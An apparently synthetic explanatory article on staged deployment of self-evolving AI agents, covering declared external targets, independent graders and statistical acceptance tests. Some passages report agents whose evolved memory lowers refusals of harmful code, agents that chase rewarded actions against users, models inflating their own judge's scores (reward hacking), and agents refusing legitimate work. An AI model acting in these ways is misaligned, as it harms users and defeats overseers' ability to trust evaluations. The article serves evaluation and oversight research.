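# Staged deployment of self-evolving AI agents against declared external targets

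## What self-evolving agents are and why they are released in stages

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that makes lasting changes to its own components based on experience or feedback. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. For example, it looks up an order, runs a program or sends a payment, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Unlike an ordinary agent, which starts each task from the same state, a self-evolving agent keeps something from earlier tasks, such as a note about what went wrong, that changes how it behaves later.

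Staged deployment puts such changes into use gradually. The operator first runs the changed agent where it can do no harm, then gives it a small share of the real work, and widens its use only while the results meet a declared external target. This target is a measure of success that must come from outside the agent. The operator writes it down before judging the change, and the agent cannot alter it.

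Research on self-evolving agents is new. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by what an agent changes, and when, how and where it does so. Much of the research is described as recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system might also get better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 173 preprints with that phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, 153 of them from 2026.

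### What an agent consists of

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) coupled with a scaffold, or harness, of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The scaffold is much easier to change than the model. Updating the model's weights, the numbers set during training, requires data and computing power, while the agent can add a line to its own memory in a moment without help.

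Take a customer-service agent at an online shop, which answers complaints and can pay refunds. Any of its parts could change:

| Part | What it is | A lasting change in the shop's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Notes from past cases | It adds a rule about parcels that never arrived |
| Prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | It adds an instruction to ask for the order number first |
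| Skill | A saved procedure for one type of task | It stores a routine for orders that arrive in two deliveries |
| Tool | A program or service through which the agent acts | It writes a script that queries the courier's tracking records |
| Code | The control program that fixes the order of steps | It moves the fraud check to after the payment |
| Weights | The numbers inside the model | It trains the model on conversations that customers rated highly |
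| Improver | The procedure that generates and selects updates | It starts to draw lessons from complaints only |
| Evaluator, or verifier | Anything that judges an output or an update | It replaces "correct under the policy" with "the customer was satisfied" |

The improver is the hardest of these to spot because it can look like any other prompt. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coding agent. A rule for choosing which corrected attempts go into the agent's training belongs to the improver because it shapes how the agent learns, whereas an instruction to run the tests before submitting a patch shapes how the agent works.

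An operator can also block updates to some parts of an agent. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents that process credit applications. The update engine may modify only named, individually testable units, such as the check on who really owns a company.

### One update, from failure to adoption

Pu and colleagues divide an update into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. The shop's agent can go through all four steps for a single refund rule.

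Suppose the agent's memory contains the rule "If the courier reports a parcel lost, refund in full." A customer writes that her parcel never arrived. The courier's record lists it as delivered without a signature. The agent refuses a refund, she complains, and a human supervisor refunds her.

In the diagnosis, the agent reviews the conversation in light of the supervisor's decision and traces the failure to its rule, which covers only losses that the courier admits. But one overturned refusal is weak evidence for a lasting rule. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a self-evolving system for answering questions about data, recommends basing lasting updates on related cases gathered over time. *Hippo* (2026), a memory framework for agents, also avoids relying on a single attempt. It compares several attempts at one task, all made with the same policy and memory, and draws candidate lessons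 from their decisions and outcomes.

The agent then proposes a new rule that gives a full refund whenever a customer says a parcel did not arrive. The agent with this rule is the candidate, and the version now in use is the incumbent. The rule would have prevented the complaint, but it is a bad one because it ignores the courier's record and pays out on parcels that the customer signed for. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety risks that arise as agents' memories change, includes a customer-service case with the same error, in which an agent applies its memories of refunds for lost packages to goods that were signed for.

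Whether the evaluation catches the mistake depends on the verifier. If the verifier uses customers' ratings, the candidate will probably score well, because people who get their money back tend to be pleased. Those ratings are a development signal, the score or feedback that the agent uses to propose and choose its changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish this signal from an audit, an assessment of the result that played no part in those choices. The candidate would fail two audits that the shop could run on the refund rule. The first uses two hundred old disputes that the agent has never used (held-out tasks). The candidate decides them as if it had been on duty at the time (a backtest), and the shop compares its decisions with those of its own reviewers. The second is an executable check, a test that a computer runs and that returns pass or fail, which here would confirm that the candidate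 gives no automatic refund where a signature exists.

The agent now drafts a narrower rule, which pays only if there is no signature on record. If the agent saw how it did on the first two hundred disputes, the new rule should not be tested on them again. Lonkar (2026) states in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that once an audit result has helped to modify a candidate, that sample is no longer fresh for the modified version. So the shop draws new cases, and the narrower rule passes. It is implemented only if it also meets the acceptance test, which determines whether a candidate may replace the incumbent.

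The example is invented, but agents much like it exist. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes one that serves simulated bank customers. Its model never changes. After each conversation, the agent is told whether it acted correctly and, in one version of the experiment, is also given the right sequence of actions for any case it got wrong. It then writes one rule for its memory, in the form "when this, then that". It succeeded 2.6 times as often as the same model without memory when it received corrections, and 1.6 times as often when it received only the verdict. These figures come from the maker of the memory system. They are based on four passes over the same 97 tasks, so they mostly measure whether the agent could remember a lesson about a case it had already seen. New customers are a harder test. No human reviewed the rules in the experiment; only automatic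 filters checked for malicious, worthless or duplicate entries before the rules were used.

### How deep a change goes

The refund rule alters one entry in memory. An agent that rewrites the standard for a good refund makes a different kind of change, which needs different evidence. Wang and colleagues organized their survey, *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), around this difference. It sets out five levels of self-evolution, L0 to L4, which Chen and colleagues describe as running from outputs to evaluation criteria.

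Chen and colleagues, drawing partly on that survey, sort changes into four kinds that roughly illustrate the range between the two extremes. A task-local correction changes only the current answer, as when the shop's agent takes back a wrong refusal before the chat ends. A persistent change alters something that later tasks will use, such as the memory rule. A structural change revises the agent's improver, and a criterion change revises the evaluator or what counts as success. One agent can make several of these changes at once.

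Pu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues specify external evidence, criteria for promoting the update and controls for recovery at each level. Their survey also contains a reliability ladder for trustworthy updates and a matched-audit principle. As Chen and colleagues explain the principle, the evidence must suit the component that changed, and the audit tasks must never have been used to select a change, a checkpoint (a saved state of the system) or a setting. Fresh refund cases would be enough to audit a new refund rule but not a new improver, because a better improver should show in the updates it goes on to produce.

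Labels such as "L2" are not comparable across papers, because the scales differ. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), for example, has its own scale, L0 to L3, which grades how much a robotics study has demonstrated, from adaptation within one attempt up to a proven gain in the improver.

In a post on X, Tencent (2026) announced the survey and gave the survey's core principle as "no update should control the only evidence used to accept itself". This allows an agent to write tests, score its own drafts and report the results, as long as the decision to accept an update also rests on evidence the agent doesn't control. Control covers more than tampering. Lonkar notes that a candidate can change the mechanism that will later produce evidence about it, for example by altering the format in which the evaluator sees its answers.

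Experiments show that without such outside evidence, a system's updates can pass evaluation without improving its performance on the task. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model was trained against its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, but accuracy on a hidden answer key did not change. In a robotics study they also cite, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed tests, but the robot never completed the target task. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* calls the underlying fault objective capture, which occurs when one judge supplies both the goal of the updates and the evidence for auditing them. The paper's remedy is to compute both from fixed, deterministic labels, which only operators who have such labels can do.

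### Why a test of one version does not cover the next

A test result describes only the version that was tested. This causes little trouble with conventional software, which stays the same until somebody releases a new version. A self-evolving agent can become a new version after every conversation. One run of the banking experiment had 388 conversations, each of which could end with a new rule.

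An agent should be retested when its memory changes, even if the underlying model has not. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software bugs three times and distil strategies from its own attempts. They gave it requests for harmful code before and after. With the strategies available, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were identical in both tests, and nobody had tried to corrupt the memory. This was one agent on one model, and the size of the drop may not carry over to others, but it shows that identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour.

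Shao and colleagues also describe a service agent that comes to associate refunds with happy customers and offers them to people who never asked. That example is an illustration, but they tested for this kind of behavior using 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, to the detriment of the user or the business.

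A rising score can hide this kind of damage. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) followed agents that became more useful on legitimate tasks but also encountered more attacker-controlled content, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have recorded a gain. Faults can also persist after the conditions that caused them are gone. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which rigged benchmark tasks led an agent to adopt a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark. Even without rigged tasks, according to *Hippo*, experience that accumulates without consolidation can erode early gains and eventually leave an agent worse off than with no memory.

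### Staged release, a practice from software

Retesting every version closes part of the gap, but some failures appear only in use. Lonkar points out that a candidate can pass a benchmark and still fail under real load, interact with tools in unexpected ways, or cause effects in the world that restoring an earlier configuration will not undo. Software companies met the first two problems long before agents existed, when they began updating online services while people were using them. Agent operators have borrowed three of those companies' routines.

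In shadow mode, the new version receives the same live inputs as the old version, but its outputs have no effect. The shop's new version would decide all of the week's refund requests without paying anyone, and staff would compare its decisions with the old version's.

A canary is a release limited to a small share of traffic, permissions or sites, with set conditions for stopping. The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. For the shop, one refund request in a hundred might go to the candidate, and the release would stop if payouts passed a fixed sum.

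Rollback restores the earlier version. Software teams keep that version ready to run so that they can end the trouble from a bad release within minutes, while they are still looking for the cause. Recovery is the larger job of repairing the damage the faulty version did. For example, rollback quickly restores an old refund rule, but it doesn't recover the money paid out under the new one.

These routines depend on the candidate staying the same throughout the trial. If the shop's agent keeps rewriting its rules during the canary, the version running on Friday is not the one the shop tested on Monday. The candidate therefore has to stay frozen, and anything it learns has to wait for the next round. The evaluation also has to be sound. Lonkar, whose own framework has so far run only in a statistical simulation, warns that a canary cannot repair an invalid comparison.

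How much each stage can reveal depends on how quickly an error shows, how much expense or damage it causes first, and how independent the check is of the agent. A broken program can fail its tests within minutes, with almost no expense or damage, on a machine that the agent does not control. A bad refund rule may surface only when someone checks the accounts. A robot's mistake can break the robot, and a clinical agent's mistake may show up in a patient months later. In research practice, the independence of checks varies with the type of output. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Their counts are approximate, since an AI assistant did most of the coding and agreed with the settled codes on 81% of the items in a checked sample. Of the 65 studies in fields with verifiable answers, 57 graded the outcome purely by running it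 or by comparing it with reference labels. None of the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed outputs could do that. Most of them combined several kinds of grader, four relied on another model as judge, and five reported no audit beyond the tasks used in development.

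## How to declare an external target before the agent changes itself

A target declaration is a short document that states the external target, which the operator dates before the agent proposes any change. Without one, an operator could look at a candidate's results first and usually find some measure on which it improved to use as the target. Scientists do much the same when they preregister a question before running an experiment.

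The declaration specifies the task population, the measure, the smallest gain that counts, and what must not get worse. It also specifies the baseline and its budget, the sealed tasks, the time horizon, who owns the grader, and who may amend any of these terms.

### What each entry has to settle

The task population is the range of tasks that the operator wants to draw a conclusion about, including the share of each kind. For the online shop, "customer service" is too vague, but "refund requests from the last quarter, in the proportions in which they arrived" is specific enough. Researchers are often imprecise about this too. Of the 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 27 presented a broader scope than they tested. In a random subset that a human also coded, 55% did.

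The declared measure has to get worse when the agent fails at what matters. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes clinical agents that can get worse the more they refine themselves, while standard metrics don't show the decline. For example, if 3 patients in 100 have a symptom, an agent that never reports it is right 97% of the time. A declaration for an agent that detects symptoms should use both the share of affected patients it finds and its false alarms.

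The smallest gain that counts depends on what an improvement is worth and how noisy the evaluation is. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied seven methods of evolving agents on six models, using over ten million model calls. Helpful candidates existed, but selecting by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, so errors built up over the rounds. An operator can estimate the noise by scoring the unchanged current agent several times. If those scores vary by three points, a candidate could meet a declared minimum of one point by chance.

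Constraints cover what the agent could lose while the main score rises, including earlier abilities and safety. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found that adapting to new kinds of task can erode earlier abilities, whether the agent changes its workflows, skills, memory or model. Safety needs two limits, one on harmful requests carried out and one on legitimate requests refused. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe, because it reinforces the habit of acting rather than refusing. Experience of refusing harmful requests reduced the damage but made agents turn down legitimate ones. An operator who limits only the harmful requests carried out may therefore end up with an agent that refuses ordinary work.

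The baseline is normally the incumbent, frozen and given the same budget as the candidate. A candidate that makes three attempts at each task will tend to beat an incumbent that makes one, even if the incumbent would do equally well with three. To attribute a gain to self-evolution, an operator also has to compare it with what the same resources would have achieved otherwise, for example through a longer search with the original agent. Only 33 of the 90 studies matched budgets in a comparison of this kind. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses a baseline agent that works through the same stream of tasks but never updates itself. Subtracting the baseline's change in score from the evolving agent's removes any rise that would have happened anyway, such as one caused by easier tasks late in the stream.

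The time horizon is the round or date of the measurement, fixed in advance because an operator who can stop at any point will be tempted to report the peak. Eleven of the 90 studies reported their best checkpoint on the same benchmark they used for evaluation. The effect of this varies but can be large. DataFoundry, one system in the census, did best after two rounds, and another round cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

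### Independent tasks and independent graders

The entries on sealed tasks and on the grader's owner determine whether the audit is independent, which requires both task independence and grader independence. Task independence means that the audit tasks play no part in selection, as the matched-audit principle requires. Grader independence means that the audit grader does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the search.

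Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical loop to show what goes wrong without task independence. An improver makes 99 proposals, none better than the original agent. The loop accepts any proposal that scores higher than the incumbent, and because each score contains some random error, it accepts about four on average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the loop will report an expected gain of about five points. The expected gain on fresh tasks is zero, because the reported gain comes purely from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Real loops are messier, since errors on shared tasks are correlated.

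Fresh tasks do nothing about a biased judge. Suppose the judge that guides the search favours long answers, so the agent's answers grow longer over many rounds. The operator then unseals a set of new questions and has the same judge score the answers. The questions are new, but the judge still likes long answers, and the score goes up. This audit has task independence only. Chen and colleagues put the error into a formula, in which every quantity is an expected value:

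audited gain − true gain = λ × (increase in the judge's bias in favour of the agent's outputs)

Here λ (lambda) is the fraction of the development judge's bias that the audit grader shares. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way, and 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's. If the updates raised the bias by ten points and the audit grader shares half of it, the audit overstates the gain by five points. Using a judge from a different model family does not guarantee a low λ, because different families can have the same bias. To estimate λ, the operator needs a reference without the bias, such as an executable check, a fixed set of labelled answers, or an expert panel whose members have been shown to agree.

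*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can diverge from their accuracy when it is trained on those judgments. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and checked its final answers against a key that was not used in judging or training. Across 1,319 test problems and three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept the rest of the set-up, the inflation disappeared, which suggests that the judge caused it, not the training method.

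Using more judges did not solve the problem. After training, a Llama model accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to approve an answer, they accepted an average of 65% of the wrong ones. Making the judge write down its own solution before comparing it with the agent's did help. In a sample of 128 problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, against 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the result. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a weaker judge did worse when it wrote its own solutions first, because most of them were wrong.

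The size of the gap depends on the setting. It cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, which Zhou deliberately kept high by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap was about nine points. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, inflation appeared in three of five runs. The models were small and most of the problems had a single correct number as the answer, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to other agents. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, and an operator whose agent drafts letters or plans has no answer key to reveal it.

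### Five claims and the evidence for each

An operator should also write down which claim the measurement is meant to support, because a higher final score supports only some of them. Chen and colleagues separate five:

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product gain | The final agent is better than the initial one | A gain on held-out tasks at an equal evaluation budget, from a grader independent of the development judge | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
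| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Audit scores for each retained round on a fixed set of tasks | An audit at the end only |
| Repeatability | The process would produce gains again | Two or more audited reruns of the whole process, with the spread of results | Repeated tests of one evolved agent |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting agent at the same budget, with an audit of the successors | A better final agent, or an improver that can edit itself |
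| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves grow | Repeated comparisons of improvers over a stated period, with the total cost | A few rounds in which development scores accelerate |

The five claims are not cumulative. For example, a process may reliably end with a better agent even though some rounds make it worse. An operator who only wants to replace the incumbent with a better agent can declare a product gain and ignore the other four.

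Improver gain is the claim that makes self-improvement recursive, and it is the easiest to get wrong, because an improver's results depend on the agent it starts from. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the old improver happened to work on A and the new one on B, the new one would look better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. More rounds of the same run can't show which improver is better, because the agent and the improver change together. A swap test solves this by giving both improvers the same starting agent. In a swap test of MetaRSI, one of the systems in the census, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In a swap test of AIDE², the two improvers ended at 0.782 and 0.780, and the system's developers reported the result as inconclusive.

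### How often studies supply this evidence

Chen and colleagues began their census with the 173 preprints that their search for "recursive self-improvement" had found by 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 describe running a self-improving system, report an experiment and claim an improvement. Ninety of the 114 call their own system recursive self-improvement, and the other 24 use the idea only as motivation.

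The evidence is strongest for product gains. Of the 90 studies, 81 reported some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) used tasks that had played no part in selection. Of the other 27, 14 also used the evaluation tasks to make choices, five used held-out tasks for only part of their headline result, and eight did not explain how they kept the evaluation tasks separate.

Of the 90 studies, 45 claimed accumulation. Of those, 27 audited across rounds or checkpoints, but only seven reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, which is necessary to show the two diverging. ECG-RSI, a system for reading electrocardiograms, shows why reporting both is useful. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback set fell from about 40% to 21%, while its successive gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. A more extreme case is the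 robot mentioned earlier, which never completed its target task, even after 123 rounds.

Only 20 of the 90 studies (22%) audited two or more reruns of the whole process. Cost is probably part of the reason, since a rerun may mean training a model again. The gap in evidence for improver claims has more to do with study design. Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of them reported a related comparison, nearly always in their own favour. Only four compared the old and new improvers from the same start at equal budget, and three more used the same start without stating equal budgets. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, which shows whether letting the improver change helps, but not whether a later improver beats an earlier one on the same agent.

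The counts deserve some caution. The AI assistant that did most of the coding backed each code with a passage from the paper. A human coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's codes. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the human in 174. Chen and colleagues used the settled codes for those 30 studies and revised their coding rules for the rest, but no human checked most of the remaining studies' codes one by one. The improver comparisons are an exception, because an independent coder assessed them separately.

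In the human-coded sample, 45% of the self-described recursive studies used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% audited two or more reruns. The headline figures of 60% and 22% may well be too high, though the sample contains only 22 such studies. The census also covers only what papers report, so it counts an unreported experiment as missing. The search misses similar work under other names, but a comparison set of 20 well-known works, 18 of them from outside the search, showed much the same pattern, with at least partly held-out product evaluation in 95% and audited reruns in 25%.

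### A completed declaration for a coding agent

Consider an invented firm whose agent repairs bugs in payment software and revises its own prompts, skills and memory between rounds. The firm could declare the following:

| Entry | Declaration |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Product gain only |
| Task population | Reproducible bugs in the firm's four payment programs, 40% minor and 60% serious, as in the past year |
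| Measure | The share of bugs for which the agent's first submitted patch passes hidden tests |
| Smallest gain | Five percentage points; the unchanged incumbent varies by about two |
| Constraints | No drop of more than five points on 300 older bugs; no new serious security fault; no rise in harmful requests carried out or in ordinary requests refused |
| Baseline and budget | The incumbent as saved on 1 October; both versions use the same model and get one submission and two dollars of computing per bug |
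| Grader and owner | Tests that the quality team writes and owns, on a machine the agent cannot reach |
| Sealed tasks | 500 unseen bugs in the declared mix; the team replaces them once their results have influenced a revision |
| Time horizon | The version after round five, whatever earlier rounds scored; a count of reversed patches 60 days after release |
| Amendments | The head of quality and the product owner, jointly and in writing, and only for candidates not yet tested |

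A vague target, such as "The agent should fix more of our bugs, as judged by our review model," would allow a false gain in at least two ways.

A change in the mix of bugs can look like an improvement in the agent. Say the agent fixes 80% of minor bugs and 20% of serious ones. In a month when 40% of the bugs are minor, it fixes 44% overall. If 70% are minor the next month, it fixes 62%. The firm would see an 18-point improvement in an agent that had not changed. The declared 40–60 mix prevents this, and so does running the incumbent on the same bugs.

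The other is the review model. If this model also guided the agent's updates, the agent can learn to write patches that the model approves whether or not they work. Zhou found this effect in code without any training. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and chose among them using its own judgment. When it chose from 16 solutions instead of one, the gap between its approval and the hidden test results grew from 20 points to 59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The firm's hidden tests would have caught this if they cover what the software is supposed to do.

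### When the target may change

A fixed target can go out of date if the firm retires one of its programs, discovers that some hidden tests reject correct patches, or finds that the agent now solves nearly every sealed task. These are good reasons to amend the declaration, but a disappointing score is not. Because it can be hard to tell afterwards which reason prompted a change, the amendment should apply only to candidates that nobody has tested yet. Chen and colleagues recommend recording each change, the reason for it, who approved it, and the results before and after it on an unchanged reference.

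*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for changing the criterion continually. It argues that existing search methods assume a fixed criterion, and it lets learned evaluators improve alongside the agents in tasks such as writing papers and proofs. The system checks each replacement evaluator against fixed objective or human labels. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the panels that score its proofs include the system's own grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 against 4.08 for a human-engineered one, so it only matched the baseline. The fixed labels made the evaluators comparable with each other but did not guarantee that they scored the agents' work accurately. Of the 14 studies in the census whose systems changed their own evaluator, rubric or tests, eight reported no such fixed reference.

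A target can also stop working even if nobody changes it, because releasing an update changes the agent's surroundings. Customers who learn that the shop refunds every missing parcel may report more of them. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated card games and other multi-agent environments. It compared the updates that a fixed verifier ranked best with those that did best once the surroundings had responded. In 51 of 90 cases, the two sets had no update in common. In a further experiment with Leduc poker, a simplified card game, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements were harmful when the opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% were harmful when they had eight.

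Wang and colleagues also prove that the verifier is guaranteed to choose the best option, which may be to keep the incumbent, only when that option's true lead over the others is more than twice the verifier's largest error. If scores can be off by three points, the verifier may overrate one update by three and underrate another by three, so only a lead of more than six points guarantees the right choice. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and nobody knows how often real users would reverse a gain. Still, it is a reason to declare a measurement for some weeks after release, as the firm does with its reversed patches, and to amend the sealed test if its results keep disagreeing with that measurement.

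After any amendment, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Pu and colleagues warn that a revised criterion can raise scores without any gain in performance. The operator therefore needs a frozen snapshot of each adopted version, including its prompts, memory, tools, code and weights. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* saves six such snapshots along each run and scores them on held-out tasks, separately from the training process.

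To compare two versions across an amendment, the operator runs each version under both targets. Suppose version 5 scored 52% under the old target and version 6 scores 61% under the new one. If version 5 scores 60% under the new target, eight of the nine points came from the amendment and one from the agent. If version 6 scores 49% under the old target, it has lost some ability that the old target measured, and the people who approved the amendment should decide whether they meant to give that up. None of these scores should reach the improver, because the tasks would then no longer be sealed. The operator also has to keep the snapshots runnable, which may not be possible if the agent calls a model on someone else's servers. The operator should run the old version under the new target before the provider retires that model.

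## How to decide whether an update has really improved the agent

To decide whether an updated agent has met the target, operators usually score it and the current version on a small set of tasks and keep the update if it scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and argues that self-evolution most often goes wrong at this step, because researchers have put nearly all their effort into generating changes and very little into deciding which ones to keep.

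The more changes an operator tests, the more likely they are to accept a useless one. Suppose an agent proposes 100 useless changes, and the operator's test wrongly accepts such a change 5% of the time. On average, the operator will accept five of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Greedy acceptance, which means adopting any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent, is usually worse. If the operator scores both versions afresh each round, a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent will score higher nearly half the time.

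### Noise, repeated attempts and reused tasks

Noise affects even a single comparison. An agent that can fix 60% of all bugs will fix a larger share of one sample of 40 and a smaller share of another, and it may answer the same question differently if asked twice. Adding tasks reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many.

When many updates are tested, some useless ones pass by chance, as in the earlier loop of 99 useless proposals. The same thing can happen within a single round if the agent offers eight candidates and the operator takes the one with the highest score. A stricter threshold for each test prevents this, but using fresh tasks for every test would not.

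Reusing the test set creates a different problem, because the results start to shape the candidates. Suppose the shop's agent sees its score on 200 old disputes rise after it adds a rule about damaged boxes. It writes more such rules, and the score keeps rising because many of those disputes happen to involve damaged boxes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that this problem is not covered by the standard corrections for multiple tests, which assume that nobody used the test set to write the candidates.

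The simplest defence is to select changes using tasks the agent did not learn from. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) compares this with selecting on the same tasks, using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent that selected changes on the tasks it had learned from scored 100% on those tasks but 66.7% on the final test. With separate selection tasks, it scored 67.3% on the final test. Using separate tasks therefore barely changed the agent's final performance in this experiment, but it avoided relying on a score that overstated that performance by 33 points.

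The final audit still needs its own tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) does this for one of its methods, using one set of tasks to accept or reject new skills and another to measure the result. Lonkar also recommends an access log that records which candidate was tested on which audit tasks and whether any result reached the agent.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

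A paired test removes the noise that comes from one version getting easier tasks than the other. The operator runs both versions on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. If the updated version is no better than the current one, it should succeed on at most half of the remaining tasks.

Suppose both versions fix the same 24 of 40 bugs and both fail on another six. The candidate alone fixes seven, and the incumbent alone fixes three. The candidate scores 77.5% and the incumbent 67.5%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the versions differ on only ten bugs. A fair coin would land heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time. To pass at the 5% level, the candidate would have to fix at least nine of those ten bugs.

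This calculation is valid only if the operator chose the number of tasks in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes how teams tend instead to watch a dashboard and release the agent when the number looks good enough. Each look is another chance for noise to push the number past the threshold, and with enough looks it nearly always will.

### The betting test

ZayxShawn's test allows the operator to look after every task. It treats the comparison as a gambling game in which an imaginary player bets on the candidate. The player starts with a wealth of 1, and each task changes it as follows:

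new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λx)

Here x is +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The stake λ is the fraction of wealth the player bets on each task. The operator accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated error rate, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

ZayxShawn sets λ at 0.5 and α at 0.05, so a win multiplies wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the threshold is 20. Seven straight wins bring wealth to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so the operator can stop and accept. The candidate with seven wins and three losses ends at 2.1. Nine wins and one loss would pass the ordinary paired test but give 19.2 here, just below the threshold. The test is slightly less sensitive because it allows the operator to stop at any time.

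Stopping early is safe because a useless candidate gives the player a fair game at best. If the candidate is as likely to lose as to win, each round multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance. These average to 1, so expected wealth does not grow. If a player who quits on reaching 20 got there in more than one game in 20, average wealth would exceed 1, which a fair game does not allow. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator checks. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality, and they call tests that rely on it anytime-valid.

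A betting test is fair only if a useless candidate is no more likely to win the next round than to lose it, whatever the earlier results. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that the test can fail when outcomes depend on each other, even if the average success rate is as assumed. For example, eight versions of the same bug could turn one lucky fix into eight straight wins. An agent that keeps learning during the test creates a similar dependence. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that resetting the agent once before the evaluation does not make the later records independent. The operator should switch off learning during the test and start every task from the same saved state.

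### How the betting test performed

ZayxShawn tried the test, called PACE, on agents that rewrite their own prompts. The agents ran on small Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some used a second arithmetic set, SVAMP, or science questions from ARC-Challenge. The acceptance rule used the same 40 problems every round. A separate pool of 120 problems showed whether each accepted change had really helped.

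In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that deleting it was the one large improvement available. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 42% of them on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% on the 3-billion-parameter model brought no gain on the separate pool. PACE accepted only the deletion in all five runs on each model. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did the same, so most of the benefit came from testing properly rather than from betting. Stopping early let PACE use about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

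In another experiment, no real improvement was available, and the agents answered with some randomness, as deployed agents do. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE made about one change in three runs on each of the two smaller models and none on the largest.

The guarantee applies only to individual candidates. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of accepting it is at most 5%, provided the game is fair in the sense above. There is no limit for the run as a whole, so 100 useless candidates could produce five false acceptances on average. The proof also doesn't cover the effect of reusing the 40 problems to steer later proposals, which ZayxShawn treats as a question for experiments. The experiments tested only prompt changes on one family of small models.

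### One error budget for the whole run

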